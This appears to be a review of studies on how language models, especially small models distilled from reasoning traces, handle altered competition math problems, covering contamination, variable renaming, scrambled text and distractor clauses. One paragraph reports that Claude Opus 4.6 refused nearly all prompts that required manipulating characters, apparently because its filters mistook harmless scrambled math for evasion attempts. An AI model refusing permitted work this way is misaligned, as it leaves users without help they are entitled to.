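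Three of the eleven templates in the main set of published examples have the same answer in every version, so they cannot detect a model that has memorised that answer. One of them asks for the acute angle between two lines, but it changes both slopes together so that the angle remains 45 degrees.

The template for a lottery problem from AIME 2024 has a more serious fault. Jen picks four numbers from the set S = {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 10}, and the template replaces only the final 10, so putting in 15 gives {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 15}. Yao and colleagues mean all the whole numbers from 1 to 15, for which their formula gives 376. But the set as written still has ten members, so the answer is still 116. A model that takes the set literally gets no credit for this version, and its answer looks the same as one recited from the original problem.

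### What the small models lost

The abstract reports average relative drops in the strict score of 47.9% on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025 across six 7-billion-parameter models. Yao and colleagues present these as results for models trained with reinforcement learning, but the reported averages can be reproduced only by including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model from which several of the others descend. Without it, the average drops are 38.5%, 56.6% and 67.4%.

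The six models were trained in quite different ways. Light-R1-7B-DS descends from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student, and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B appears to as well. The developers of Light-R1-7B-DS fine-tuned it on about 3,000 further examples with answers by R1, so it still learned only from a teacher's traces. Skywork's developers used reinforcement learning instead. Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, SimpleRL-Zoo-7B and Oat-Zero-7B were trained with reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen models that had not learned from R1. The table gives each model's accuracy on the originals, followed by its relative drops. The last four models were among the strongest available in mid-2025.

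| Model | Type | AIME 2024 | Loose drop | Strict drop | AIME 2025 | Loose drop | Strict drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-R1-7B-DS | From R1 student | 40.8% | 0.6% | 41.7% | 32.7% | 7.3% | 47.7% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | From R1 student | 41.5% | 6.0% | 42.3% | 24.0% | 2.4% | 37.3% |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | No R1 traces | 15.8% | 15.5% | 72.5% | 10.0% | 26.0% | 87.8% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | No R1 traces | 23.8% | 14.1% | 64.1% | 12.5% | 7.9% | 76.9% |
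| Oat-Zero-7B | No R1 traces | 34.0% | 34.3% | 62.3% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base model | 10.8% | 27.1% | 70.0% | 4.8% | 34.2% | 100% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | No R1 traces | 51.7% | 1.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 13.5% | 43.2% |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | No R1 traces | 55.6% | 15.7% | 47.6% | 26.5% | 4.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base model | 8.8% | 9.6% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 21.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Frontier, 2025 | 86.8% | 5.1% | 15.1% | 81.5% | 7.9% | 24.8% |
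| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Frontier, 2025 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 17.4% | 82.6% | 8.1% | 25.4% |
| SEED-THINK-v1.6 | Frontier, 2025 | 87.5% | 5.5% | 16.1% | 81.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| o4-mini-high | Frontier, 2025 | 91.8% | 2.7% | 14.9% | 93.4% | 6.8% | 17.8% |

The two descendants of DeepSeek's student lose much more than the four frontier models by the strict score, but not by the loose score. The descendants' average loose drop is about 3% on AIME 2024 and 5% on AIME 2025, compared with about 5% and 8% for the frontier models. The other measures show the same pattern. On AIME 2025, Light-R1-7B-DS lost 2.4 points and 0.11 in log-odds, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 lost 6.3 points and 0.37 in log-odds.

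The comparison with the other small models also goes against the claim that distillation causes brittleness. Oat-Zero-7B started from 34.0% on AIME 2024, not far below the two distilled models, and lost a third of its average accuracy. Reinforcement learning may have made Skywork-OR1-Math-7B more robust, but it cannot explain why Light-R1-7B-DS, which was trained without it, had only small drops under loose scoring. But Light-R1-7B-DS is the only one of the thirteen models that learned just from a teacher's traces, so VAR-MATH does not show whether the student models in the DeepSeek, OpenThinker and OpenReasoning families would do as well.

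The token limit is another reason for caution. Yao and colleagues allowed the 7-billion-parameter models only 8,192 tokens per response, a quarter of the limit for the 32-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens, and those for hard problems are probably much longer. Light-R1-7B-DS scored about ten points lower on AIME 2024 than the student model it is based on did in other tests with longer limits, so it probably missed many problems because its responses were cut off. If a model runs out of tokens on both the original problem and its changed versions, that problem does not add to the measured drop. The drop that VAR-MATH measured in distilled models may therefore mainly reflect problems with short solutions, where these models may be more robust.

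### Checking the comparison

The original and altered tests don't cover the same problems. Yao and colleagues could make templates for 37 of the 40 AMC problems, 24 of the 30 from AIME 2024 and 25 of the 30 from AIME 2025, but the original scores appear to cover every problem. On the original AIME 2024, the scores of all nine smaller models match a whole number of right answers out of 480 (sixteen attempts at 30 problems), and none matches a whole number out of 384 (sixteen attempts at 24 problems).

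The six missing problems from AIME 2024 could therefore create or hide a drop. Light-R1-7B-DS solved an average of 12.2 of the 30 originals, and its loose score amounts to 9.7 of the 24 altered problems. If the new numbers had no effect, it must have solved the other 2.5 among the six omitted problems, which is plausible because that is about the same rate as on the rest. Oat-Zero-7B solved an average of 10.2 originals, and its loose score amounts to 5.4 altered problems. If the new numbers had no effect, it must have solved 4.8 of the six omitted problems but fewer than a quarter of the others. That is unlikely, so the new numbers probably caused at least part of its drop.

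The strict drops need a different check, a strict score on repeated originals. Yao and colleagues did not report one, but their results allow a rough estimate. They print a standard deviation beside each score, presumably for a single run. If pᵢ is the model's chance of solving problem i, the variance of one run's score on n problems is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n².

For Light-R1-7B-DS, a standard deviation of 5.1 points on 30 problems means that pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) averages 0.078. The average of pᵢ² is then 0.408 − 0.078 = 0.330, so the model would solve the same original problem twice in a row about 33% of the time. Its chance of solving it five times in a row is therefore at most 33% and, by Jensen's inequality, at least 17%. The same calculation gives narrower ranges for two other models.

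| Model | Original solved five times in a row (estimate) | Altered versions all solved (strict score) |
|---|---|---|
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 17% to 33% | 23.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 24% to 36% | 23.9% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 29% to 33% | 12.8% |

Light-R1-7B-DS might have scored just as low by answering the unaltered problems five times, so its strict drop of 41.7% is not evidence that it depends on the published numbers. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B is at the edge of the range that inconsistency alone would produce, and the new numbers may have hurt it slightly. Oat-Zero-7B is far below its range, so inconsistency alone cannot explain its result. The three estimates are rough because of the missing problems, but they fit the loose scores. On AIME 2024, the new numbers clearly hurt only Oat-Zero-7B, the one model of the three that had not learned from R1.

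One possible reason is contamination. On AMC 2023 the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a loose drop of 38.5%, compared with 2.6% for Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and 3.5% for Light-R1-7B-DS.

### Large swings on one simple problem

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) points the other way, using a much simpler test built from templates of short family puzzles. In the best-known puzzle, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Even GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two of the strongest models at the time, often failed. The models did better on control problems of a similar form, so Nezhurina and colleagues ruled out trouble with reading the text or the numbers.

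Guha and colleagues tested distilled models and two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini, on six versions of a related puzzle about friends that all require the same solution. Each model answered each version 100 times, with up to 30,720 tokens per answer, so truncation is an unlikely cause of failure. OpenThinker-32B, an earlier and larger relative of OpenThinker3-7B, was right almost every time on two versions and almost never on another, a difference too large to be due to chance. OpenThinker3-7B had lower success rates overall. The OpenAI models varied much less, and each was right more than 70% of the time across this puzzle and two others.

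The distilled models still did much better than ordinary language models. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 averaged below 20% on the three puzzles, despite having more than ten times as many parameters as OpenThinker-32B. Most 32-billion-parameter reasoning models scored far higher, although DeepSeek's distilled model of that size did not. Training on reasoning traces seems to have made these models more capable without making them consistent.

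The swings are strong evidence that the models are sensitive to small changes, but not that distillation causes this sensitivity. QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3-7B, also varied. Guha and colleagues found that models trained only by fine-tuning varied as much as models that also had reinforcement learning. The OpenAI models might differ because of their size, training data or something else in their undisclosed training.

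The sampling temperature may also have exaggerated the contrast. Guha and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, which raises the odds between two possible next tokens to the tenth power. If a single token decides the answer, and a model gives the right one a probability of 55% and a wrong one 45%, it will pick the right one 88% of the time at this temperature. If another version of the problem reverses those probabilities, the model's success rate falls to 12%. At a temperature of 1, it would fall only from 55% to 45%. The comparison with o1-preview may therefore be uneven, because OpenAI did not let users control how that model chose its tokens, as Mirzadeh and colleagues noted in their own tests.

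These results don't contradict the loose scores in VAR-MATH. A model's accuracy can vary widely between versions of each problem and still average the same as on the originals, provided that the originals are not especially easy for it. The loose scores show that the two distilled models gained little from the published numbers. The family puzzles show that a student may solve one version reliably and fail the next for no mathematical reason. It is unclear whether this happens on contest problems, because the estimate for Light-R1-7B-DS is consistent with such swings but doesn't require them. The family puzzle results also come from only six versions of one puzzle, which is a narrow basis for a general claim.

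### Arithmetic slips and harder values

New numbers can also cause errors by making the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by asking Gemma2-9B and Phi-3-medium bare questions such as "What is x plus y?", with at least 1,000 cases for each operation and answer length. Addition was nearly perfect for numbers of up to four digits. Most final answers in GSM-Symbolic have fewer than five digits, although three-digit answers are more common than in GSM8K.

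They then extracted the equations from Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and checked whether the two sides were equal. The equations were correct 98.9% of the time on the GSM8K originals, 98.3% on the new versions and 97.1% on those with two extra clauses. At these rates, a solution with eight calculations, the most that GSM8K normally requires, would have no arithmetic errors 91.5% of the time on the originals and 87.2% on the new versions. Arithmetic errors would account for about four points of a drop of nearly eight, and for less in shorter solutions. With two extra clauses, the share of solutions without arithmetic errors would fall another eight points to 79.0%, while the model's accuracy fell by a further 37 points. Most of the errors on the longest problems must therefore come from setting up the wrong calculations, whether through misreading the problem or using a wrong method.

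This division between slips and wrong methods depends on which values a study happens to use. Most studies draw them at random. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, instead searched 100 templates from GSM-Symbolic, and as many each from finance and engineering, for versions that a given model would find difficult. They measured difficulty by how unusual the model's response was. For each template they collected 200 correct responses to other versions and averaged the model's internal activations over each one. They then calculated

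distance = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where h is the average activation for the new response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the averages for the correct ones. This is a form of the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if it is unusual compared with the normal spread. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM-Symbolic, a wrong response had a greater distance than a right one 80% of the time. Measures based only on the problem text did little better than a coin toss, so it is hard to tell in advance which values will cause trouble.

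The search starts from one version and changes the names and numbers one slot at a time. An estimate that takes little compute removes most candidates, the full distance ranks the rest, and the most difficult versions go on to the next round. The search produced drops up to five times as large as random sampling did. These are worst cases, not typical losses. For example, a model that solves 95% of all versions loses five points on a random sample, but it has a 99% chance of failing at least one of 100 independent versions. A perfect search could therefore bring this model's score close to zero even though its average accuracy stayed the same.

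Mondorf and colleagues read responses by Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to versions of the same templates. At low distances most were correct, at medium distances they typically contained small arithmetic errors, and at high distances the reasoning often broke down altogether. Since every version required the same method, a model's correct solution to one is weak evidence that it will apply the method to another. This finding applies to ordinary instruction-tuned models. The seven that Mondorf and colleagues tested, from the Llama, Qwen-2.5 and Phi-4 families, include none of the students trained on R1's traces. A search of this kind on a distilled model and an undistilled one of the same size would show whether distillation makes such breakdowns more common.

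## Reworded problems and scrambled text

Rewording a problem keeps its numbers the same, so harder arithmetic cannot explain a drop in accuracy. The model may have trouble understanding the new text, or it may have relied on a memory of the original problem that the new wording doesn't trigger. Published tests range from changing the story to scrambling the text so heavily that the model must decode it before doing the mathematics.

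### New stories for old competition problems

Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, reworded problems as a teacher might from one class to the next. They chose 130 competition problems that contain both a variable and a real-life setting, half from MATH and half from the website Art of Problem Solving (AoPS). Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote two new versions of every problem, with a different story and variable letter, and the researchers checked all 520 versions by hand. They tested 34 models. The table shows six students from DeepSeek and two from NVIDIA, all fine-tuned on reasoning traces, and two frontier models of 2025. The last three columns give changes in percentage points.

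| Model | Originals | Rewordings | Change | MATH half | AoPS half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4% | 63.8% | −11.5 | −5.3 | −17.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.4% | 48.8% | −9.6 | −8.0 | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.1% | 67.1% | −6.0 | −8.1 | −3.9 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | 83.1% | 82.1% | −0.9 | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | −0.3 | −3.3 | +2.7 |
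| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 68.4% | 67.5% | −0.9 | +1.3 | −3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 80.0% | 78.8% | −1.1 | −1.9 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 83.1% | 81.5% | −1.5 | +0.4 | −3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 97.7% | 96.9% | −0.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 96.3% | +0.2 | −1.5 | +2.0 |

The abstract reports drops of 9–11% for smaller models, but only the two students with 1.5 billion parameters lost that much. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B lost 2.2 points, and the even smaller Qwen3-0.6B gained 3.2 from a score of only 34.5%. These two are imperfect controls because Alibaba also trained its small Qwen3 models partly on the outputs of larger ones. Size mattered a great deal among the students. The four with 8 billion parameters or more lost at most 1.5 points, close to GPT-5's loss and less than Claude Opus's 3.3.

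Each model answered each problem only once, so chance affects the scores. If a model solves a problem with probability p however it is worded, the difference between its score on the original and its average score on the four rewordings has a variance of 1.25 × p(1 − p). Over 130 problems, the standard error is at most 4.0 points for DeepSeek's smallest student and 4.4 for NVIDIA's. Their drops are about two and a half times as large, so rewording probably did hurt them, but these are the two largest drops among 34 models and so tend to overstate the effect. The 6.0 points that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student lost could be due to chance.

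Such results can vary widely between tests. In an earlier post for the education company MathGPT.ai, Khanna, Rastogi and colleagues reported that Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning each lost 13.33% when problems were rephrased. In MathRobust-LV, which shares two authors with that post, Qwen3-8B gained 1.8 points and Phi-4-reasoning lost 3.1.

Truncation is another possible cause, since Kirtane and colleagues limited responses from open models to 14,000 tokens. DeepSeek's newer 8-billion-parameter student, from May 2025, solved 77% of the MATH originals, while the much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 86%. That ranking makes little sense unless the newer model's long traces were often cut off. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which is DeepSeek's smallest student with further reinforcement learning, started from almost the same accuracy as its parent (59.1%) and lost only 3.4 points.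 The extra training may have made the model less sensitive to wording or taught it to finish sooner.

At least one rewording also changed the mathematics. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and their employer pays them per dog. The ratio of their pay would be the same whether Denali took on 4x more dogs or x of Nate's dogs went to Denali, so (16 + 4x)/12 = (16 + x)/(12 − x) and x = 5. In the new version, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. The ratio of her first editions to his signed copies would be the same whether she got 4y more first editions or Bob gave her y signed copies. Bob's signed copies don't add to her first editions, so the equation becomes (16 + 4y)/12 = 16/(12 − y), which gives y = 8, but the answer key still has 5. Faults like this must be rare or easy to overlook, because GPT-5 matched the key on 504 of the 520 versions. A small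 model that takes the text literally would still lose credit for them.

Kirtane and colleagues illustrate brittleness with a lottery problem that asks for the number of sets of six numbers from 1 to 46 whose product is a power of ten. Qwen3-4B found the right eleven candidate numbers in both the original and the reworded version. It then correctly counted four valid sets in the original, but only two in the reworded version. The wrong count is an execution error, and without repeated attempts we can't tell whether the new wording caused it.

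### Renamed variables

A milder edit changes only the symbols. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) applies this edit to 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024 to build the PutnamGAP benchmark. Putnam-AXIOM had already renamed variables in some of its problems, but PutnamGAP compares four kinds of new name. In one problem, a buoy is made of a cylinder with a cone at each end, and the task is to find the shape that gives it the greatest volume for a given surface area. The radius r and height h become "radius" and "altitude" in the descriptive version, "monument" and "daybreak" in the unrelated one, and strings of random letters in the garbled one. In the misleading version, the volume is called "surfacearea".

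A fifth version, the kernel rewrite, changes the problem's objects or parameters, and therefore the answer, but is meant to keep the same solution plan. In the buoy problem, it removes one cone and halves the height of the other. A language model wrote these versions, and five copies of OpenAI's o3 all had to approve each one twice in a row.

Hao and colleagues tested 18 models, none of them from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill, OpenThinker or OpenReasoning families. These five cover the range of scores:

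| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 75.2% | 74.3% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| o3 | 51.5% | 52.8% | 47.6% | 49.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28.6% | 26.9% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 25.1% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | 23.0% | 22.2% | 21.7% | 21.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.5% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 3.0% |

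No model lost more than 5.6 points from any kind of renaming, while kernel rewrites lowered scores by up to 15.2 points. Hao and colleagues conclude that stronger models are no better at applying a plan in a new setting. That holds when losses are measured in points, but as a share of their original scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19% on the kernel rewrites and GPT-4o lost 54%.

The buoy problem also shows why a kernel rewrite can be harder than its original. Let t be the ratio of height to radius. In the original, a common factor cancels when the solver sets the derivative to zero, leaving 2√(1 + t²) = 3t and the simple answer t = 2/√5. In the rewrite, nothing cancels, so the solver has to square both sides and find the root of 15t³ − 32t² + 96t − 128 = 0, which is about 1.552. Both versions follow the same five-step plan, but the algebra in the rewrite leaves many more chances for mistakes.

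To check for this, Hao and colleagues had another language model compare the difficulty of each pair without seeing any test results. It rated 487 rewrites harder than their originals, 27 easier and 537 equally hard. On those 537 pairs, scores fell by an average of 3.4 points across the 18 models, compared with about 10 on the whole set. The worst kind of renaming lowered scores by 2.0 points on the same problems. Much of the kernel drop therefore seems to come from added difficulty.

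The paper's other headline measure is the share of a model's originally solved problems that it missed in a new version. The median was 40% for renaming and 70% for kernel rewrites. A model that solved 25% of the originals and then missed 40% of those would fall to 15% unless it also solved problems it had previously missed. Actual scores fell by only a few points, so models must have gained nearly as many problems as they lost. Most of these gains and losses probably reflect the inconsistency of single attempts.

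Two smaller tests found larger effects. On 159 MATH problems, GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI's smallest model of that generation, lost 21.4 points when the variables had garbled names. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model from 2026, lost 11.8 points from garbled names on a sample of 100 Putnam problems, so recent models can still be sensitive to names. People who know a problem well can also find more damaging edits than a program can. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes expert edits that keep the answer but exploit conventions or unstated assumptions. On one problem, such edits cut the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from 70% to 20%. That problem was chosen for its effect, so the drop is weak evidence of typical losses.

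### Whether reasoning first helps

Distilled math models write a long trace before they answer, which could make them less sensitive to unfamiliar wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model from late 2025. They damaged the text of six multiple-choice tests, only one of which is about mathematics, by adding typos, deleting common short words or inserting extra spaces. The model answered once with step-by-step reasoning and once without.

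| Claude Opus 4.5 | Clean text | Damaged text | Drop in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 | 0.33 |
| With reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 | 0.32 |

Reasoning reduced the drop by 0.41 points. But it also reduced the number of errors on clean text, and damaging the text raised the number of errors by about a third with or without reasoning. This suggests that reasoning makes the model more accurate but not much less sensitive to the text. Romanou and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the reasoning traces, and it gave lower marks to those that followed damaged text. The result may not carry over to small distilled math models, since Brittlebench doesn't include any.

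Paraphrasing the questions lowered scores far less than damaging individual words did. Claude Opus 4.5 lost only 0.4 points from the worst of three kinds of paraphrase, and the Qwen models with 4 to 32 billion parameters lost between 0.5 and 1.2. All these models lost at least 6.5 points from the worst damage to individual words. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points from paraphrases, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so the questions may be more conventional, and therefore easier, than ones people would write.

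The largest drop on GSM8K, where models write out a solution, is doubtful. Qwen3-32B fell from 65.1% to 20.5% when extra spaces, line breaks or quotation marks surrounded the question. But Kirtane and colleagues measured 94.7% on the GSM8K test set for Qwen3-8B, a model from the same family with a quarter of the parameters. Qwen3-32B therefore probably lost points on the clean questions because of how it formatted its answers, and the padding may have made that worse.

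### Thirteen ways to scramble a problem

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 transformations to AIME 2024 and 2025 problems. A short program can reverse each transformation, and the numbers, logic and answer stay the same. The table shows each transformation applied to the words "Ten people sit" from the round-table problem. A slash marks a new line, and "Find the area." stands for a second problem.

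| Transformation | Result |
|---|---|
| Double negation | not not Ten people sit |
| Opposites | Ten people stand (with "stand" defined as "sit") |
| Wrappers | Ten 3(people) sit (with "3(people)" defined as "people") |
| Two problems mixed by line | a labelled line from each problem in turn |
| Two problems mixed by word | Ten Find people the sit area. |
| Two problems mixed by character | TFeinn dp etohpel ea rseiat. |
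| Sentences reversed | the last sentence comes first |
| Words reversed | sit people Ten |
| Characters reversed within words | neT elpoep tis |
| Rail fence (zigzag across rows) | T.n.p.o.l. .i. / .e. .e.p.e.s.t |
| Rectangle (clockwise around the edge) | Ten p / t...e / i...o / s elp |
| Horizontal snake | Ten peo / tis elp |
| Vertical snake | T pplsi / eneoe t |

The prompt explains the rule in plain English and tells the model to recover the original text before solving the problem. Only the double negations come without a rule, because they don't need one. The model therefore never has to guess how the text was changed, and a person could decode every version with pen and paper.

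Golikov and colleagues tested eight models. Three are students: the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OpenReasoning-Nemotron, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The other two open models are gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507. The three closed models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, were among the strongest of early 2026. The open models made sixteen attempts at each problem and the closed ones eight.

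Averaged over the 13 transformations, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost 47% and the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron lost 53%. All the open models, including the larger students, did worse on reversed text and on the grids, and DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student fell to 0% on the hardest character puzzles. The largest average loss reported for any open model was 54%, so neither of the larger students can have lost much more than the smallest one.

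Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as the 7-billion-parameter student, but mostly because it refused nearly all the prompts that required it to manipulate characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its restrictions. The score is a fair measure of how often Claude answered such prompts correctly, but it is weak evidence about Claude's mathematical ability.

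### Decoding or mathematics

Golikov and colleagues conclude that open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard text. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that these models cannot reliably decode the problems. All the models did fairly well with double negations, opposites and wrappers, which leave most words intact. Accuracy collapsed when the transformation broke words into characters.

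Language models have particular trouble with characters because they read text as tokens. A common word such as "people" is usually a single token, so the model has no direct access to its spelling. Reversed, the word becomes "elpoep", which the model receives as several unfamiliar fragments. To decode it, the model must know each fragment's spelling and reorder the letters. Ordinary AIME problems don't require this, and a student model's training traces are unlikely to include many examples of it.

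Six of the 13 transformations rearrange individual characters: mixing two problems by character, reversing the letters of each word, and the four grids. A model that failed all six completely and lost nothing on the other seven would have an average drop of 6/13, or 46%, close to the measured 47% and 53%. The actual losses didn't follow this exact split, but a model could have an average drop of about 50% without any weakness in mathematics. A benchmark with fewer character puzzles would have produced a much smaller average drop from the same models.

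Comparing the two snake patterns most clearly separates the effect of decoding from that of mathematics, because both contain the same AIME problems. Every other row of the horizontal snake reads normally, while the vertical snake puts almost all neighbouring letters of the original text on different rows. On the 2024 exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% with the horizontal snake and 65% with the vertical one, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking fell from 16% to about 1%. Gemini's 34-point drop must therefore come from decoding or its side effects.

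Small decoding errors can cause a wrong answer. If a problem has 400 characters and a model recovers each one correctly 99% of the time, its chance of a perfect copy is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. Most wrong letters are harmless because the rest of the word shows what they should be, but nothing else in the text shows that a length was 26 and not 28, so even flawless reasoning from the wrong number will give a wrong answer. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of typos and filler words, reports this pattern on GSM8K, where damage to numbers accounted for most of the failures. It also describes a defence that reliably detects broken-up words but cannot restore them.

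Researchers could check this directly by asking each model only for the decoded text and comparing it with the original. They could then score the mathematics only on attempts where the model decoded the text perfectly. If a student model solved those problems as often as the unaltered ones, decoding errors would explain the whole drop in accuracy. A lower score would mean that decoding had interfered with its reasoning.

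The token limit adds to the uncertainty. Golikov and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens per response and counted any response that reached the limit as wrong. Models use some of these tokens to decode the problem before they start solving it. On the rectangle, the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved no problems, so many of its attempts probably reached the limit. Golikov and colleagues describe long, unproductive loops in these responses, so a higher limit might not have helped. Truncation cannot be the main cause of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's score of about 1% on the vertical snake, because its responses there averaged only 13,000 tokens.

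The gap between open and closed models is still real, and a student model will give worse answers than GPT-5.4 when a user pastes in badly formatted text. But the gap is poor evidence about distillation. The closed models probably have far more parameters, and their developers trained them on different, undisclosed data, which may include many exercises with ciphers and character grids. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking is not a student of DeepSeek-R1, and its average loss was only six points smaller than that of the 7-billion-parameter Nemotron. That comparison is also uneven, because the Qwen model has about four times as many parameters in total.

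### Several problems in one prompt

Golikov and colleagues tried to eliminate decoding as a factor in another experiment. They put several unaltered AIME problems in one prompt, asked the model to solve them in order, and scored only the last problem. The problems are unrelated, so the earlier ones should not affect the result. They raised the token limit to 128,000 and accepted the right answer wherever it appeared among the model's final answers.

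Every open model, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than on the same problem alone. The closed models declined less, but Golikov and colleagues tested them only with one problem and with four because of the cost. The decline cannot come from unfamiliar wording or scrambled characters, since the text is unchanged. It also isn't limited to distilled models, because Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy too.

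Golikov and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each new token draws on earlier ones. For a token t, the attention weights on all earlier tokens add up to 1. The share that goes to a region R of the text is

μ(t) = Σ Aₜⱼ, summed over all tokens j in R,

where Aₜⱼ is the weight on token j. They averaged this share over the tokens of the fourth solution, with the three earlier problems and their solutions as the region. In the middle and late layers of the network, between 10% and 16.5% of attention went to this irrelevant material. They argue that earlier reasoning pollutes later reasoning, and that future models should be able to clear their working memory between steps.

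The measurement is weaker evidence than it appears. If all four problems and solutions were equally long and attention were spread evenly over them, the three earlier ones would receive about 86% of it. Even if a third of all attention went to the opening instructions, as it did in some layers, the earlier problems would still receive 58%. By that standard, the models ignored most of the irrelevant text. To show that the remaining attention does harm, Golikov and colleagues would need to find more of it in failed attempts than in successful ones, or improve accuracy by blocking it.

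The format may also be a cause. A student's training examples usually contain one problem and one trace, so a prompt with four problems is unfamiliar even if its wording is ordinary. The last solution also begins after a lot of text, perhaps more than most training traces contain. Putting an equally long passage of unrelated prose before a single problem would test whether length alone causes the decline. Length could also affect results on the scrambled problems, because a model that decodes a grid letter by letter generates thousands of tokens before it starts the mathematics.

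## Irrelevant information added to the problem

A distractor leaves the original text of a problem intact, so the solver has nothing to decode and no harder arithmetic to do. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. Adding a single irrelevant sentence to GSM8K problems noticeably lowered the accuracy of the models of the time. A sentence unrelated to the story is fairly easy to spot, however, and later researchers wrote distractors that fit the problem better.

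### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues created GSM-NoOp in 2024 from the same templates as GSM-Symbolic, adding clauses that look relevant but require no calculation ("NoOp" is short for "no operation"). In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

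The next table compares GSM-NoOp with the ordinary GSM-Symbolic versions, which come from the same templates and differ mainly in lacking the extra clause.

| Model (2024) | Without clause | With clause | Points lost | Share lost | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 | 78% | 2.95 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1% | 22.3% | 56.8 | 72% | 2.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 37.6 | 41% | 2.24 |
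| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 | 34% | 2.39 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 | 30% | 2.18 |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 | 17% | 1.31 |

The abstract's "up to 65%" is Phi-3-mini's loss in percentage points from its score on the full GSM8K test. The two small open models lost more than the four OpenAI models on all three measures. *GSM-Noise*, a benchmark of grade-school problems with other kinds of noise, also found closed models more robust than open Llama and Qwen models. But none of the six models in the table is a student fine-tuned on a teacher's reasoning traces.

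Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. For example, the models often treated the word "discount" as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context. The researchers suspect that the training problems contained only the information needed to solve them, so the models never had to ignore a number.

### Whether the added clause matters

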